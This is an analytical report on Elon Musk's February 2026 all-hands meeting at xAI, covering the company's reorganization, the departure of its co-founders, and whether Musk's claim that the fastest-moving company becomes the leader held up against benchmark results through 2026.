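# Elon Musk's February 2026 all-hands meeting at xAI

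## What was the meeting, and what led up to it?

On the evening of Tuesday, 10 February 2026, Elon Musk addressed the staff of xAI, the artificial intelligence company he founded in 2023, at an all-hands meeting. The next day xAI posted a 45-minute video of the meeting on X, the social network it owns. In the video, Musk and his colleagues explain the company's reorganization into four product teams and give dates for coming products. They also predict, among other things, that AI could make ordinary programming unnecessary by the end of the year. Musk ends by saying he wants a satellite factory on the Moon.

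xAI had just had a turbulent week. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought it eight days before the meeting, and two more of its co-founders had said that they were leaving, the second of them on the day itself.

### xAI, Grok and X

xAI's main product is Grok. The name covers both a family of large language models (programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text of their own) and the chatbot through which people use them. The encyclopedia article *xAI (company)* lists twelve founders, Musk and eleven researchers. They entered a market that OpenAI's ChatGPT already dominated, and Grok was still far behind when the meeting took place. Babu and Hu, reporting for Reuters, cited January 2026 figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb: Grok's website had about 3.4% of the traffic to AI chatbots, against 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini. Those figures cover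 the website Grok.com, so they say little about people who use Grok inside X.

Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in 2022, and xAI acquired it in March 2025. The acquisition gave xAI a ready-made base of users for its models, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *xAI Blasts Off*. Asplund writes in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an analysis from the investment research firm Sacra, that the seller was Musk's own holding company. Musk was therefore on both sides of the deal. Asplund estimates that by the end of 2025 xAI and X together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $3.8 billion a year, 38 times the figure a year earlier. That earlier figure covers only xAI, before it owned X, so a good part of the growth came from the acquisition.

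On Monday, 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, which again put Musk on both sides of a deal. SpaceX launches satellites for the US government and private customers, and it runs Starlink, a satellite internet service with about nine million subscribers. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, at a price that valued xAI at $250 billion. Fortune (2026) gave a reported value of $1.25 trillion for the combined company, which leaves $1 trillion for SpaceX. Neither company was traded on a stock market at the time, so the deal set these values.

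Musk's stated purpose for the merger, in the announcement quoted by DW, was to build a single "innovation engine on (and off) Earth", and in particular to put data centers in space. Asplund adds a financial motive. xAI's investors held shares in a private company, which are hard to sell, while SpaceX was preparing an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. The merger gave those investors a way to cash out. The two motives are compatible, and both are relevant to the meeting, because its last minutes are about space and the planned share sale was in the background throughout.

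### From the merger to the video

Musk apparently meant to hold the meeting in the week of the merger, but it was postponed to 10 February, according to Business Today's *xAI hits with exit wave, Elon Musk’s conducts companywide meeting* (2026). No other outlet seems to have reported the delay, so it deserves some caution. The same article says the resignations led Musk to call the meeting, which cannot be quite right if he had scheduled it before either man resigned. Musk's own account also has the reorganization coming first. He wrote on 11 February that it had taken place a few days earlier, as Gairola (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*.

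In the days between, French authorities raided X's offices as part of an investigation into child abuse images and deepfakes. Tony Wu, who led xAI's work on reasoning, then announced his resignation on X late on Monday, 9 February. Jimmy Ba, who oversaw research and safety, followed less than 24 hours later and called Tuesday his last day, according to Digital Journal. His was the sixth departure among the twelve founders. At least ten engineers also announced exits within about a week, though some had left earlier, as The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* noted. Whether these people chose to leave or Musk forced them out is a separate question.

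The staff met that Tuesday evening for the first all-hands since the merger. Two New York Times journalists, Conger and Mac (2026), heard what Musk said. Their article, *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon*, led with the lunar factory and also reported his remarks on the departures and on X. They describe the meeting as "heard by The New York Times" and don't mention a video, which suggests that they wrote before xAI released it on Wednesday.

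News reports disagree about the day of the meeting. Conger and Mac say it was Tuesday evening, as does a Business Insider report, judging by the summary in Briefly's *Elon Musk holds xAI all-hands meeting after a wave of staff departures*. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk spoke to staff on Wednesday. The Deep Dive attributes the Wednesday date to Reuters as well, but Babu and Hu say the reorganization was announced on Wednesday and give no day for the meeting.

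The meeting almost certainly took place on Tuesday. Bloomberg's article is time-stamped 10:33 p.m. UTC on Wednesday, which is mid-afternoon in Palo Alto, California, where xAI has its head office, so an evening meeting on Wednesday would not yet have begun. Bloomberg most likely mistook the date of the video for the date of the meeting.

Conger and Mac call the meeting an "hourlong talk", but the video is a quarter of an hour shorter. They may have rounded up, since every remark of Musk's that they quote is also in the video. The Business Insider report is harder to reconcile with the video because, in Briefly's summary, Musk told the meeting that the people who had left were not necessary for xAI's future. He is never that blunt in the video, where he thanks them and wishes them well. Perhaps the reporter paraphrased freely, or perhaps xAI cut something, so the video is better evidence of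 what Musk said than of what he didn't say.

### The running order

*Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the video. It is based on a copy from which an editor had cut the silences, so in the transcript the meeting ends after less than 39 minutes. It also gets most of the names wrong.

Musk opens with about four minutes on the company's record. xAI was two and a half years old, "basically a toddler", and had by his account already taken first place in voice, in image and video generation and in forecasting. It had launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that he expects to overtake Wikipedia. It was about to have a million "H100 equivalents" training its models. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, used here as a unit for the combined computing power of different kinds of chips.) From this he argues that the company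 that moves fastest ends up leading. He thanks those who have left, without naming anyone, and compares the reorganization to an embryo growing organs and, for a while, a tail.

Then he sets out the four teams:

- Grok's main model and its voice product, under Aman Madaan.
- Coding, under Manuel Kroiss, who also took charge of the software on which xAI trains its models.
- Imagine, the image and video generator, under Guodong Zhang.
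- Macrohard, under Toby Pohlen, which was to build AI that operates a computer as an office worker does and eventually runs whole simulated companies. The name is a joke about Microsoft.

The names of the leaders come from Babu and Hu, and other evidence supports most of them. Pohlen introduces himself in the video as working on Macrohard. Another speaker says that the company has picked its best engineer to lead coding. The transcript gives this engineer's name as "Micro" and "Macro", probably a nickname of Kroiss's. In March, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) described Zhang as having overseen image generation. The only source for the appointment of Madaan, the one leader of the four who was not a co-founder, is the Reuters report, which The Deep Dive repeats. Musk had given teams to three of the five co-founders who remained besides himself,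 but Zhang announced his departure on 12 March, and Fortune (2026) reported that Pohlen had also left by the middle of that month.

The product teams take up the next 14 minutes or so, and Musk usually follows a team's presentation with a forecast. The Grok speakers want Grok to move from answering questions to doing people's work, such as making a slide deck. The coding speakers say that the current Grok coding model is already helping to train its successor. They call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps produce better AI, which is then better at producing the next. Musk adds that AI may soon skip the source code that people write and directly produce the binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. After the Imagine presentation, he predicts that most of the world's AI computing will go into real-time video. After the Macrohard presentation, he says that Macrohard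 will probably become xAI's most important project.

The next eight minutes cover less visible work. One group keeps the websites running. Another brings in specialists in medicine, finance and law to judge Grok's answers, because Musk distrusts the standard public tests. The engineers who build the training software describe training Grok 3 on 100,000 H100 chips, which had to work in lockstep, with each step lasting about five seconds, while chips burned out and network links dropped. At around 30,000 chips, they found that their software did not work and had to rewrite almost half of it. One of them says about seven people did this.

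The video then cuts to a live link with the company's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where staff stand in front of newly built halls of machines. In the next segment, on X, a presenter reports that subscriptions now bring in a billion dollars a year, and Musk promises a separate chat app and X Money, a payment service so far available only to employees. Musk closes with space. He first describes orbital data centers, which are solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, and then the lunar factory with its "mass driver", an electromagnetic track that would launch finished satellites off the Moon without a rocket.

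### A recruiting pitch, and why xAI published it

Much of the video advertises jobs. Thirteen groups of employees present their work, and ten of them appeal for recruits or describe their team as the place for a certain kind of engineer to be. The exceptions are Imagine, X, and the group that works with outside specialists. A Macrohard presenter tells colleagues to go through their phone books and LinkedIn contacts for the smartest people they have worked with. Musk makes no such appeal. Babu and Hu attribute the most quoted appeal to him, a warning that xAI is "not an easy place to work". But in the transcript it comes during the Grok team's slot, and the speaker goes on to call joining xAI the opportunity of a lifetime, so the speaker is an employee, not Musk.

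Recruitment is also the best-supported explanation for why xAI made an internal meeting public. One of the coding speakers addresses people "out there" who are excited about coding, which suggests he expected outsiders to watch. Musk was also recruiting in his posts that week. On 11 February he wrote, "We are hiring aggressively," and invited anyone who liked "the idea of mass drivers on the Moon" to join (SatNews, 2026).

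Two other motives are plausible. The Times had heard the meeting, and xAI may have wanted people to see all of it, not only what a reporter selected. This could explain why the video came out so quickly, but not why the speakers appealed to outsiders before any article appeared. xAI may also have wanted to reassure investors. Babu and Hu discussed the overhaul in the context of the coming share sale and wrote that the departures had raised questions about xAI's stability. A video that projected confidence and included many large numbers could help address those questions. However, there is no direct evidence for this motive, and there is a good deal for the first.

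### Later names

SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, according to the profile of Musk that accompanies the transcript. Constantin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* that xAI took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "superintelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 4 October Musk agreed on X that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, but gave no date. By November The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* was calling the unit the "SpaceX Super Intelligence group".

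## Were the people who left dismissed, and does Musk's explanation hold?

xAI dismissed some of them, by Musk's own account, though he never said which. He explained the departures twice in about a day, and the two explanations differ on who made the decision.

### Two explanations in two days

At the meeting, Musk presented the departures as part of the company's growth. He told staff that a company that reaches several hundred people has to add structure, and that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he then thanks "the people that have departed" for "getting us this far". These remarks do not make clear whether those people resigned or were dismissed.

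He was blunter on X the next day. Oreskovic (2026), in *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*, quotes him as writing that xAI had reorganized to "improve speed of execution" and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* quotes another line of the statement: "As a company grows, especially as quickly as xAI, the structure must evolve." Musk gave growth as the reason both times, but his first account left open whether people had chosen to leave, and on X he said the reorganization had required xAI to part with them.

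The simplest way to reconcile the two is that they are about different people. A company can lay off engineers in the same week that two of its founders resign. Musk thanked everyone who had left at the meeting, while "some people" in the post may mean only those whom the reorganization pushed out.

The audience probably also affected what Musk said. xAI was filming the meeting, partly to attract recruits, and a recruiting video is a poor place to announce dismissals. By Wednesday, the press was describing an exodus, and a chief executive who says he let people go looks more in control than one whose staff walked out. *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI*, published by Newser, quotes TechCrunch as saying that his comments "seem designed to control the narrative" by making the exits look necessary. TechCrunch also pointed out that several engineers had followed the co-founders out and that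 at least three were starting something together, which is not what one would expect if xAI had simply cut the jobs it no longer needed.

The line between quitting and being fired may also be less clear at a Musk company than elsewhere. Wayt writes in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk is focused on a problem, he either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. According to Wayt, this seemed to have happened again that week at both xAI and Tesla. If that is right, both of Musk's versions could be true of the same person.

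The public evidence slightly favours resignation for Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, the two co-founders who left that week. Each announced his own exit, and Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, notes that both spoke positively about their time at the company. In his post, Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay on friendly terms with the team. But people who have lost their jobs often write warm farewells too, so the posts can't establish whether the two men resigned.

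### Who had left by then

Musk's remark at the meeting took in departures that went back almost two years. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, lists the six co-founders who had gone:

- Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024.
- Christian Szegedy, a former Google engineer, left in February 2025.
- Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start his own venture capital firm.
- Greg Yang, who had come from Microsoft, left in January 2026 for health reasons.
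- Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in the week of the meeting.

The first four cannot have lost their jobs in the February reorganization. Yang said he left because of his health, and Kosic left when xAI was about a year old, so neither exit seems to have anything to do with the later stages of a company.

Nolan also counts at least six other researchers who left in the few weeks before the meeting. Hang Gao, who had worked on video generation for Imagine, was among the technical staff who announced they were leaving. The Deep Dive also names Shayan Salehian, who worked on product infrastructure and left to start something new, and reports that several engineers planned ventures with other former colleagues. Within a year, xAI had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, had left in July 2025, and Musk had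 not replaced her.

AI researchers change employers often, and Nolan allows for that, but she still calls the scale of the exits at xAI unusual.

### What former staff said

Few of those who left have criticized the company under their own names. One who did, the researcher Vahid Kazemi, told NBC that he had quit just before SpaceX bought xAI, according to Newser. He cited 12-hour days and a lack of originality in the field, saying the major AI labs were now "building the exact same thing". He also suggested that the merger had led some colleagues to reconsider, because a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company".

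Kazemi resigned before the merger, so it can't have been his main reason for leaving. His explanation of his colleagues' departures is an inference about their motives. He suggested that some left because they thought the company had become too large to grow quickly, whereas Musk's explanation was that the company had outgrown some of its people.

The most serious complaint by a named former employee concerns a dismissal five months before the meeting. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Devin Kim filed in a California state court on 9 June. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and had a leading position within months. He alleges that his supervisor, Ba, rejected his calls for safety mechanisms in Grok, then fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. According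 to the complaint, xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, with harms ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

These are one side's claims, from a man who is seeking damages and had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment. But the allegations are specific, and a court can check some of them, such as the date of the presentation.

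The anonymous accounts are harsher. According to The Decoder, one former employee backed up another's account, saying "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", and added that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Others complained that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had shipped nothing fundamentally new compared with OpenAI or Anthropic.

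Kim, in his lawsuit, and the anonymous source both say that xAI neglected safety, but Kim blames Ba, while the source blames Musk. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's directives. Both accounts could be partly right, since Musk may have approved of safety testing in general and still objected to particular restrictions on what Grok would say. Kim also had a reason to blame Ba, who had fired him. Grok's public record makes their shared complaint believable, whoever was responsible. In 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X, and late in the year people used it to flood the network with sexualized images of real people who had not consented.

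It is less clear that concerns about safety explain the founders' departures. Ba was the founder in charge of safety and, if Kim's account is accurate, is unlikely to have resigned in protest at its neglect. Kazemi's complaints, as Newser reports them, were about hours and originality. Safety concerns may well have driven out some of the engineers who spoke anonymously, but there is little evidence that they were a main cause of the departures.

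### Testing the early-stage explanation

If Musk's explanation was right, the exits should have tapered off once the four new teams were in place. The people he picked to lead those teams should also have stayed, since he had just judged them fit for the later stage.

Musk's explanation rests on a reasonable idea. Noam Wasserman, a business scholar, studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. Starting a company and running a large one take different skills, and investors often insist on a change. In February, xAI was almost three years old and had more than 1,000 employees. Most of its founders were researchers known for their technical work, who would not necessarily enjoy managing departments or be good at it.

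Still, xAI fits Wasserman's pattern only loosely, because his figure is about chief executives and xAI's chief executive was the only founder who stayed.

What staff said at the meeting also fits poorly with Musk's explanation. A few minutes after he said that xAI needed more structure, a member of the Grok team told potential recruits that there was no "organizational overhead" to get in their way and no need to write documents. An engineer from the group that builds the training software offered people the chance not to be one of a thousand in a bigger organization. These pitches would appeal to people who suit an early-stage start-up, and Musk's explanation implies that xAI already had too many of them.

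What happened next counts heavily against the explanation. Toby Pohlen, whom Musk had put in charge of Macrohard, announced his last day in late February, about two and a half weeks after the meeting. "No one burns the midnight oil better," he told his team, in a post quoted by Business Today (2026), and he put sleeping more than eight hours at the top of his list of priorities. Musk replied on 27 February, "Thanks for helping get xAI to where it is," according to Finviz's *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (2026). That is close to how he had thanked the earlier leavers, but Pohlen was someone he had only just chosen for the next stage. (xAI reportedly paused Macrohard soon afterwards.)

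Guodong Zhang, the head of Imagine, announced his departure on 12 March, and Bloomberg also mentions Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, among that week's exits. Zihang Dai, another co-founder, had also left by mid-March. Of the original eleven besides Musk, that left Manuel Kroiss, who led the coding team, and Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator". Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving, and Nordeen left on Friday, 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

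Within seven weeks of the meeting, three of the four team leaders had left or were leaving. These reports of departures do not mention the fourth, Aman Madaan.

Musk then gave a different diagnosis. On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the ...". The Next Web dates the post to 13 March, but Bloomberg reported on Friday 13 March that he had posted it on Thursday. Musk compared the process to one that Tesla had gone through.

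Musk's statement in March that the foundations were faulty is hard to reconcile with what he said in February. The early-stage explanation depends on the founders having built something sound, which then outgrew some of them, and at the meeting he compared xAI to an embryo developing normally. Faulty foundations reflect on everyone who laid them, including Musk. He may have changed his mind during those four weeks, as more of his chosen leaders left. Or he may have already thought so in February and put it more politely to an audience that included the founders' friends and possible recruits. In either case, the February explanation was at best incomplete.

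His hiring that month supports the same conclusion. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk and a colleague were reviewing rejected job applications, and that Musk apologized to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down or never interviewed. xAI had also hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. If xAI had been rejecting people it should have hired for years, its problem was partly recruitment and had little to do with the company's age.

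### SpaceX managers take over

Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX senior vice president in charge of Starlink, took over xAI that spring. In a memo described in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, he wrote that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and announced another overhaul of the engineering teams. The Information listed him as the head of xAI on 7 May and noted that the company's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, had left in April.

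The change reached lower levels of management in June. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had been with SpaceX since 2021, took over the team of several hundred specialists who help train Grok. He replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Pasini is almost certainly the "Diego" who presented that team's work at the all-hands meeting.

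The best evidence for Musk's explanation is that managers who had run a satellite network with millions of customers were replacing researchers and a very young engineer, which is roughly what one would expect of a company that has moved into a later stage. But this took two reorganizations, and the first had put three of the founders in charge. Nicolls also gave a different reason. He wrote that xAI had to catch up, which a company may need to do at any size.

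People kept leaving. The Information later reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since the merger, in addition to the co-founders. Its sources described a mixture of layoffs, firings and voluntary departures, so Musk probably dismissed some of them and others chose to leave. The company probably lost much more than a twentieth of the people who build its models, because they are a small part of its 1,000 employees. Fifty people is about a twentieth of the whole staff, which an AI company might lose in an ordinary year. The cuts continued, and The Information later reported that about 60 people who worked on Imagine had lost their jobs in a single week.

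SpaceX could have given its own account of the departures in the filing for its share sale, but the filing never mentioned the co-founders' exodus, according to SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group. SOC complained to the US financial regulator that the omission made it harder for investors to judge the company, Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

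### Other explanations

Pressure over Grok's performance fits the events better. According to The Next Web, Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models. Nolan reports disagreements over the pace of product development, and cites a Financial Times story that Musk was frustrated that xAI's "companions", chatbots with the personality of a friend or partner, were used less than he expected. Such pressure can lead to both firings and resignations, and it does not end with a reorganization, so it can account for the exits after February as well as those before. Musk admitted in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nicolls wrote in his memo that the company as a whole was behind.

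Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from unnamed sources, and some of it is second-hand. Wu and Ba gave no such reason in the parts of their farewells that the press quoted. Pohlen wrote that he had learned more about "execution, speed, and product perfectionism" than he could have imagined, but his remark about sleep suggests that he was worn out as well as grateful.

Money from the merger may explain the timing of the departures. The Decoder reports that several former employees were using theirs to start companies, including Nuraline, an AI infrastructure start-up. An engineer who is tired of 12-hour days is more likely to leave once he can afford to. But four of the co-founders left before the merger, so money from it can't explain every departure. It also doesn't explain why Musk had to replace managers he had just appointed.

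Offers from rivals were probably a large part of why the engineers left. Meta has reportedly offered top AI researchers as much as $300 million over four years, and The Information names Meta and Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, as employers of people who left xAI. The evidence is weaker for the founders. Kosic went to OpenAI, but Babuschkin started an investment firm, Yang cited his health and Pohlen announced no new job. Other AI labs faced the same competition for staff, so competition alone doesn't explain why xAI lost every co-founder except Musk.

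The Next Web blames Musk's management style, which it says works well for building hardware but badly for research, where the best people can easily find work elsewhere. It points to Twitter, which lost about 80% of its staff within months of his takeover. But Musk dismissed a large share of those people, which weakens the comparison, since The Next Web assumes that all eleven founders of xAI chose to leave. Its argument about researchers is more convincing. People stay with a demanding boss as long as they expect to win or have nowhere better to go. By the spring of 2026, xAI's researchers had heard from their managers that they were losing, and other labs were offering them jobs.

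## Does moving faster than rivals make a company the leader?

A faster company becomes the leader only if it stays faster until it has caught up, and by early December 2026 xAI had not done so. Over the summer xAI gained quickly on its rivals, and Grok came within two points of the top of a widely followed index. About three weeks later the company was in fourth place, because its rivals had released new models too.

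### Musk's argument

Before Musk turned to the departures, he told staff that a technology company's position at any one time matters less than its "velocity and acceleration", and that a company "moving faster than anyone else in any given technology arena" will be the leader. He then claimed, in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, that xAI "is moving faster than any other company. No one's even close."

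For an AI company, velocity is how much its models improve each month, and acceleration is how quickly that rate rises. If speeds never changed, Musk's general rule would have to be true, because a faster runner eventually passes a slower one whatever the head start. His argument therefore depends on whether xAI was the fastest, whether it would remain so, and how long it would take to overtake its rivals.

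### The evidence he offered

Oddly, most of Musk's evidence was about xAI's position. He listed the fields in which he said it was number one. He also pointed out that, at two and a half years old, it was competing with companies that were five, ten or even twenty years old and had started with far more money and people.

Dividing a company's achievements by its age gives its average speed since it was founded. This measure favors latecomers such as xAI, which could start with what its older rivals had spent years learning about which methods work. It is also a poor guide to how fast xAI was moving in February 2026.

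One of the Grok speakers said that in September 2024 OpenAI had a voice assistant, while xAI had "no model, no product". Within six months, by his account, a small team had built a voice model from scratch and overtaken OpenAI. By the time of the meeting, Grok was in more than two million Teslas. If this is accurate, the team was impressively quick. But neither he nor Musk named a test that ranked Grok first, and Grok's presence in Teslas is weak evidence of quality because Musk also runs Tesla.

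Musk also said that a forecasting version of Grok 4.20, the model xAI was about to release, had beaten every other AI at predicting events, but he didn't say in which contest. Forecasting is a sensible test because a model can't have memorized the answer to a question about the future. The edited video's narrator adds that Grok was making money on the stock market. A short run of trading profits can come from luck or large risks as much as from good predictions.

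The evidence for Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, was its size. It had grown from nothing to about six million articles, compared with about seven million in the English Wikipedia, and Musk expected it to become "two orders of magnitude more comprehensive", or a hundred times as much. A language model can write articles far faster than volunteers can, so the count was bound to rise quickly. The articles' accuracy is much harder to establish, and nobody at the meeting gave a figure for it.

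Finally, Musk objected to the common public tests that others use as evidence. He wanted xAI's outside specialists to judge Grok instead, and said the only test that matters is whether those experts find its answers extremely useful and correct.

He had a point about public tests. Models can learn the questions in training because they circulate online, and companies can tune their models to do well on them. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests into one score, so that 60% of the weight falls on tests with private questions or answers. One of them grades code on whether the person in charge of a software project would accept it. But Artificial Analysis gives every company's models the same private tests. Because xAI employs the specialists who judge Grok, their verdicts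 can help it improve Grok but can't show anyone else that Grok is improving faster than Claude.

Grok did not lead the outside rankings that month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released five days before the meeting, led the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The Decoder expected the next challenge to come from OpenAI.

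Musk could reply that this was only a position. But Grok had held first place before. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Scientific American reported that it led the same index, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI. A company that is in front and moving faster than everyone else stays in front. Since xAI had lost the lead by February, at least one rival had moved faster in those seven months, as far as the index can measure it. (Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the index in January, which may account for some of the change.)

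### How long catching up takes

Suppose a company is *g* months behind the leader, measured in months of progress at the leader's pace, and advances *r* times as fast. Each month the leader gains one month of progress and the company gains *r*, so the gap shrinks by *r* − 1. The company catches up after *g*/(*r* − 1) months.

A company that is 6 months behind and 1.5 times as fast needs 6/0.5 = 12 months to catch up. If it is only 1.1 times as fast, it needs 6/0.1 = 60 months, or five years. So a faster company that starts behind will take the lead only if its speed advantage is large or lasts for a very long time by the standards of this industry.

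Acceleration closes a gap slowly at first. Suppose the follower starts at the leader's speed and gains half the leader's speed each year. After *t* years it has made up *t*²/4 years of progress, so closing a half-year gap takes about 1.4 years, or 17 months. By then the follower is moving 1.7 times as fast as the leader and would pull ahead quickly if nothing changed.

These are illustrations, since nobody knows how many months behind xAI was in February, but they suggest that a fair test is whether the gap shrank. If xAI was 6 months behind and 1.5 times as fast, it would not have caught up until February 2027, so the fact that it was not leading in December does not prove Musk wrong. But the gap should have shrunk to about a month by December.

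A small advantage in speed would be almost impossible to detect. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since late 2024. A company that was 10% faster would gain an extra 1.4 points in a year. But Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1, which is about nine months of progress at that rate. The claim that "no one's even close" could therefore be checked only if it meant a large advantage.

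### Where the argument breaks down

The formula treats the leader's pace as fixed, but rivals can speed up too, as they did in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 entered the index in fourth place on 8 July, with a score of 54. Within two days OpenAI released a model that scored 59, and on 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one that scored 57. By then six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June. Any company looking at its own progress that summer could have concluded that it was moving exceptionally fast.

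Following is also easier than leading, because a company that is behind knows that what it is trying to build is possible, and often knows roughly how to build it. *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that many of xAI's teams had one mission, to catch Claude. They treated each major update from Anthropic as the target for Grok, and even named some internal chat channels after Claude. This is a good way to catch up, but a company that has caught up has no one left to follow and may well slow down. I would call this the weakest point in Musk's argument if xAI had not already led once, in 2025, and so gained some experience of working without a target.

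AI that helps with AI research could make it even harder for a follower to catch up. A company's position affects its speed once its own models do part of its research, though Musk treats the two as separate. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used Grok 4.5 to improve the training of Grok 4.6, and its rivals can do the same with better models. If a six-month lead makes the leader's research 10% faster, the follower has to be 10% faster through its own efforts just to stop the gap from growing. A larger gap would presumably give the leader a larger speed advantage.

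This effect is stronger if the leader keeps its best models to itself, because followers can use any models it sells. Some xAI staff were using Claude for coding in the spring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

Measured speed also depends heavily on the choice of tests. In early June, Grok 4.3 scored 53.2 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4, a gap of about 8 points, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). By July, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, and the same two models scored 38 and 56, a gap of 18 points. A change of tests could therefore make a company look much closer to the leader, or much further away, even if no model had improved.

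### Grok's record after the meeting

In the spring, xAI's models improved at about the same pace as those of the leader, Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave the new model 53 points on 30 April, 4 more than the latest version of Grok 4.20, which apparently dates from 9 March. Anthropic also gained about 4 points in a similar time, from Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April to Opus 4.8, which was out by early June. Grok 4.3 was then in twelfth place, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and several from China.

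By April, the company's leaders acknowledged that it was behind. In a memo that month, reported by Business Insider, Michael Nicolls called xAI "clearly behind". On 17 April Musk wrote on X that xAI was "half the age or less" of its main competitors and had "a lot of catching up to do", as quoted in Basenor's *Elon Musk* (2026). He had cited the company's youth in February to show how fast it was, but now used it to explain why the company was behind.

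Neither statement contradicts the speed argument, because a company can be behind and still be moving the fastest. But both are hard to reconcile with the list of first places Musk gave in February.

Two later releases fit his argument much better. The table gives the best Grok model's score on the Intelligence Index just before and after each release, beside the highest score at the time. The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) and its review of that month's launches, and the August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

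| Date | Best Grok model | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Grok 4.3: 38 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 22 |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5: 54 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |

The scale shifted between July and August, but the change of about 2 points for Grok 4.5 is small compared with a gain of this size. Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The index roughly supports that comparison, with Claude Opus 4.8 only 2 points ahead. Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only Anthropic's models.

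Between early June and 12 August, the leading score rose from 56 to 63, while Grok's rose from 38 to 61. For about two months, Musk's company moved roughly three times as fast as the leader on this measure. At that rate, Grok should have taken first place a little over a week later.

SpaceXAI did not become the leader, because both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. By 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, followed by GPT-6 Astra, which scored 4 points more than the OpenAI model that Grok 4.6 had equaled. Meta had also passed SpaceXAI, which now ranked fourth among companies. Meta had been in the second tier as well, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) had described both companies' recoveries in August.

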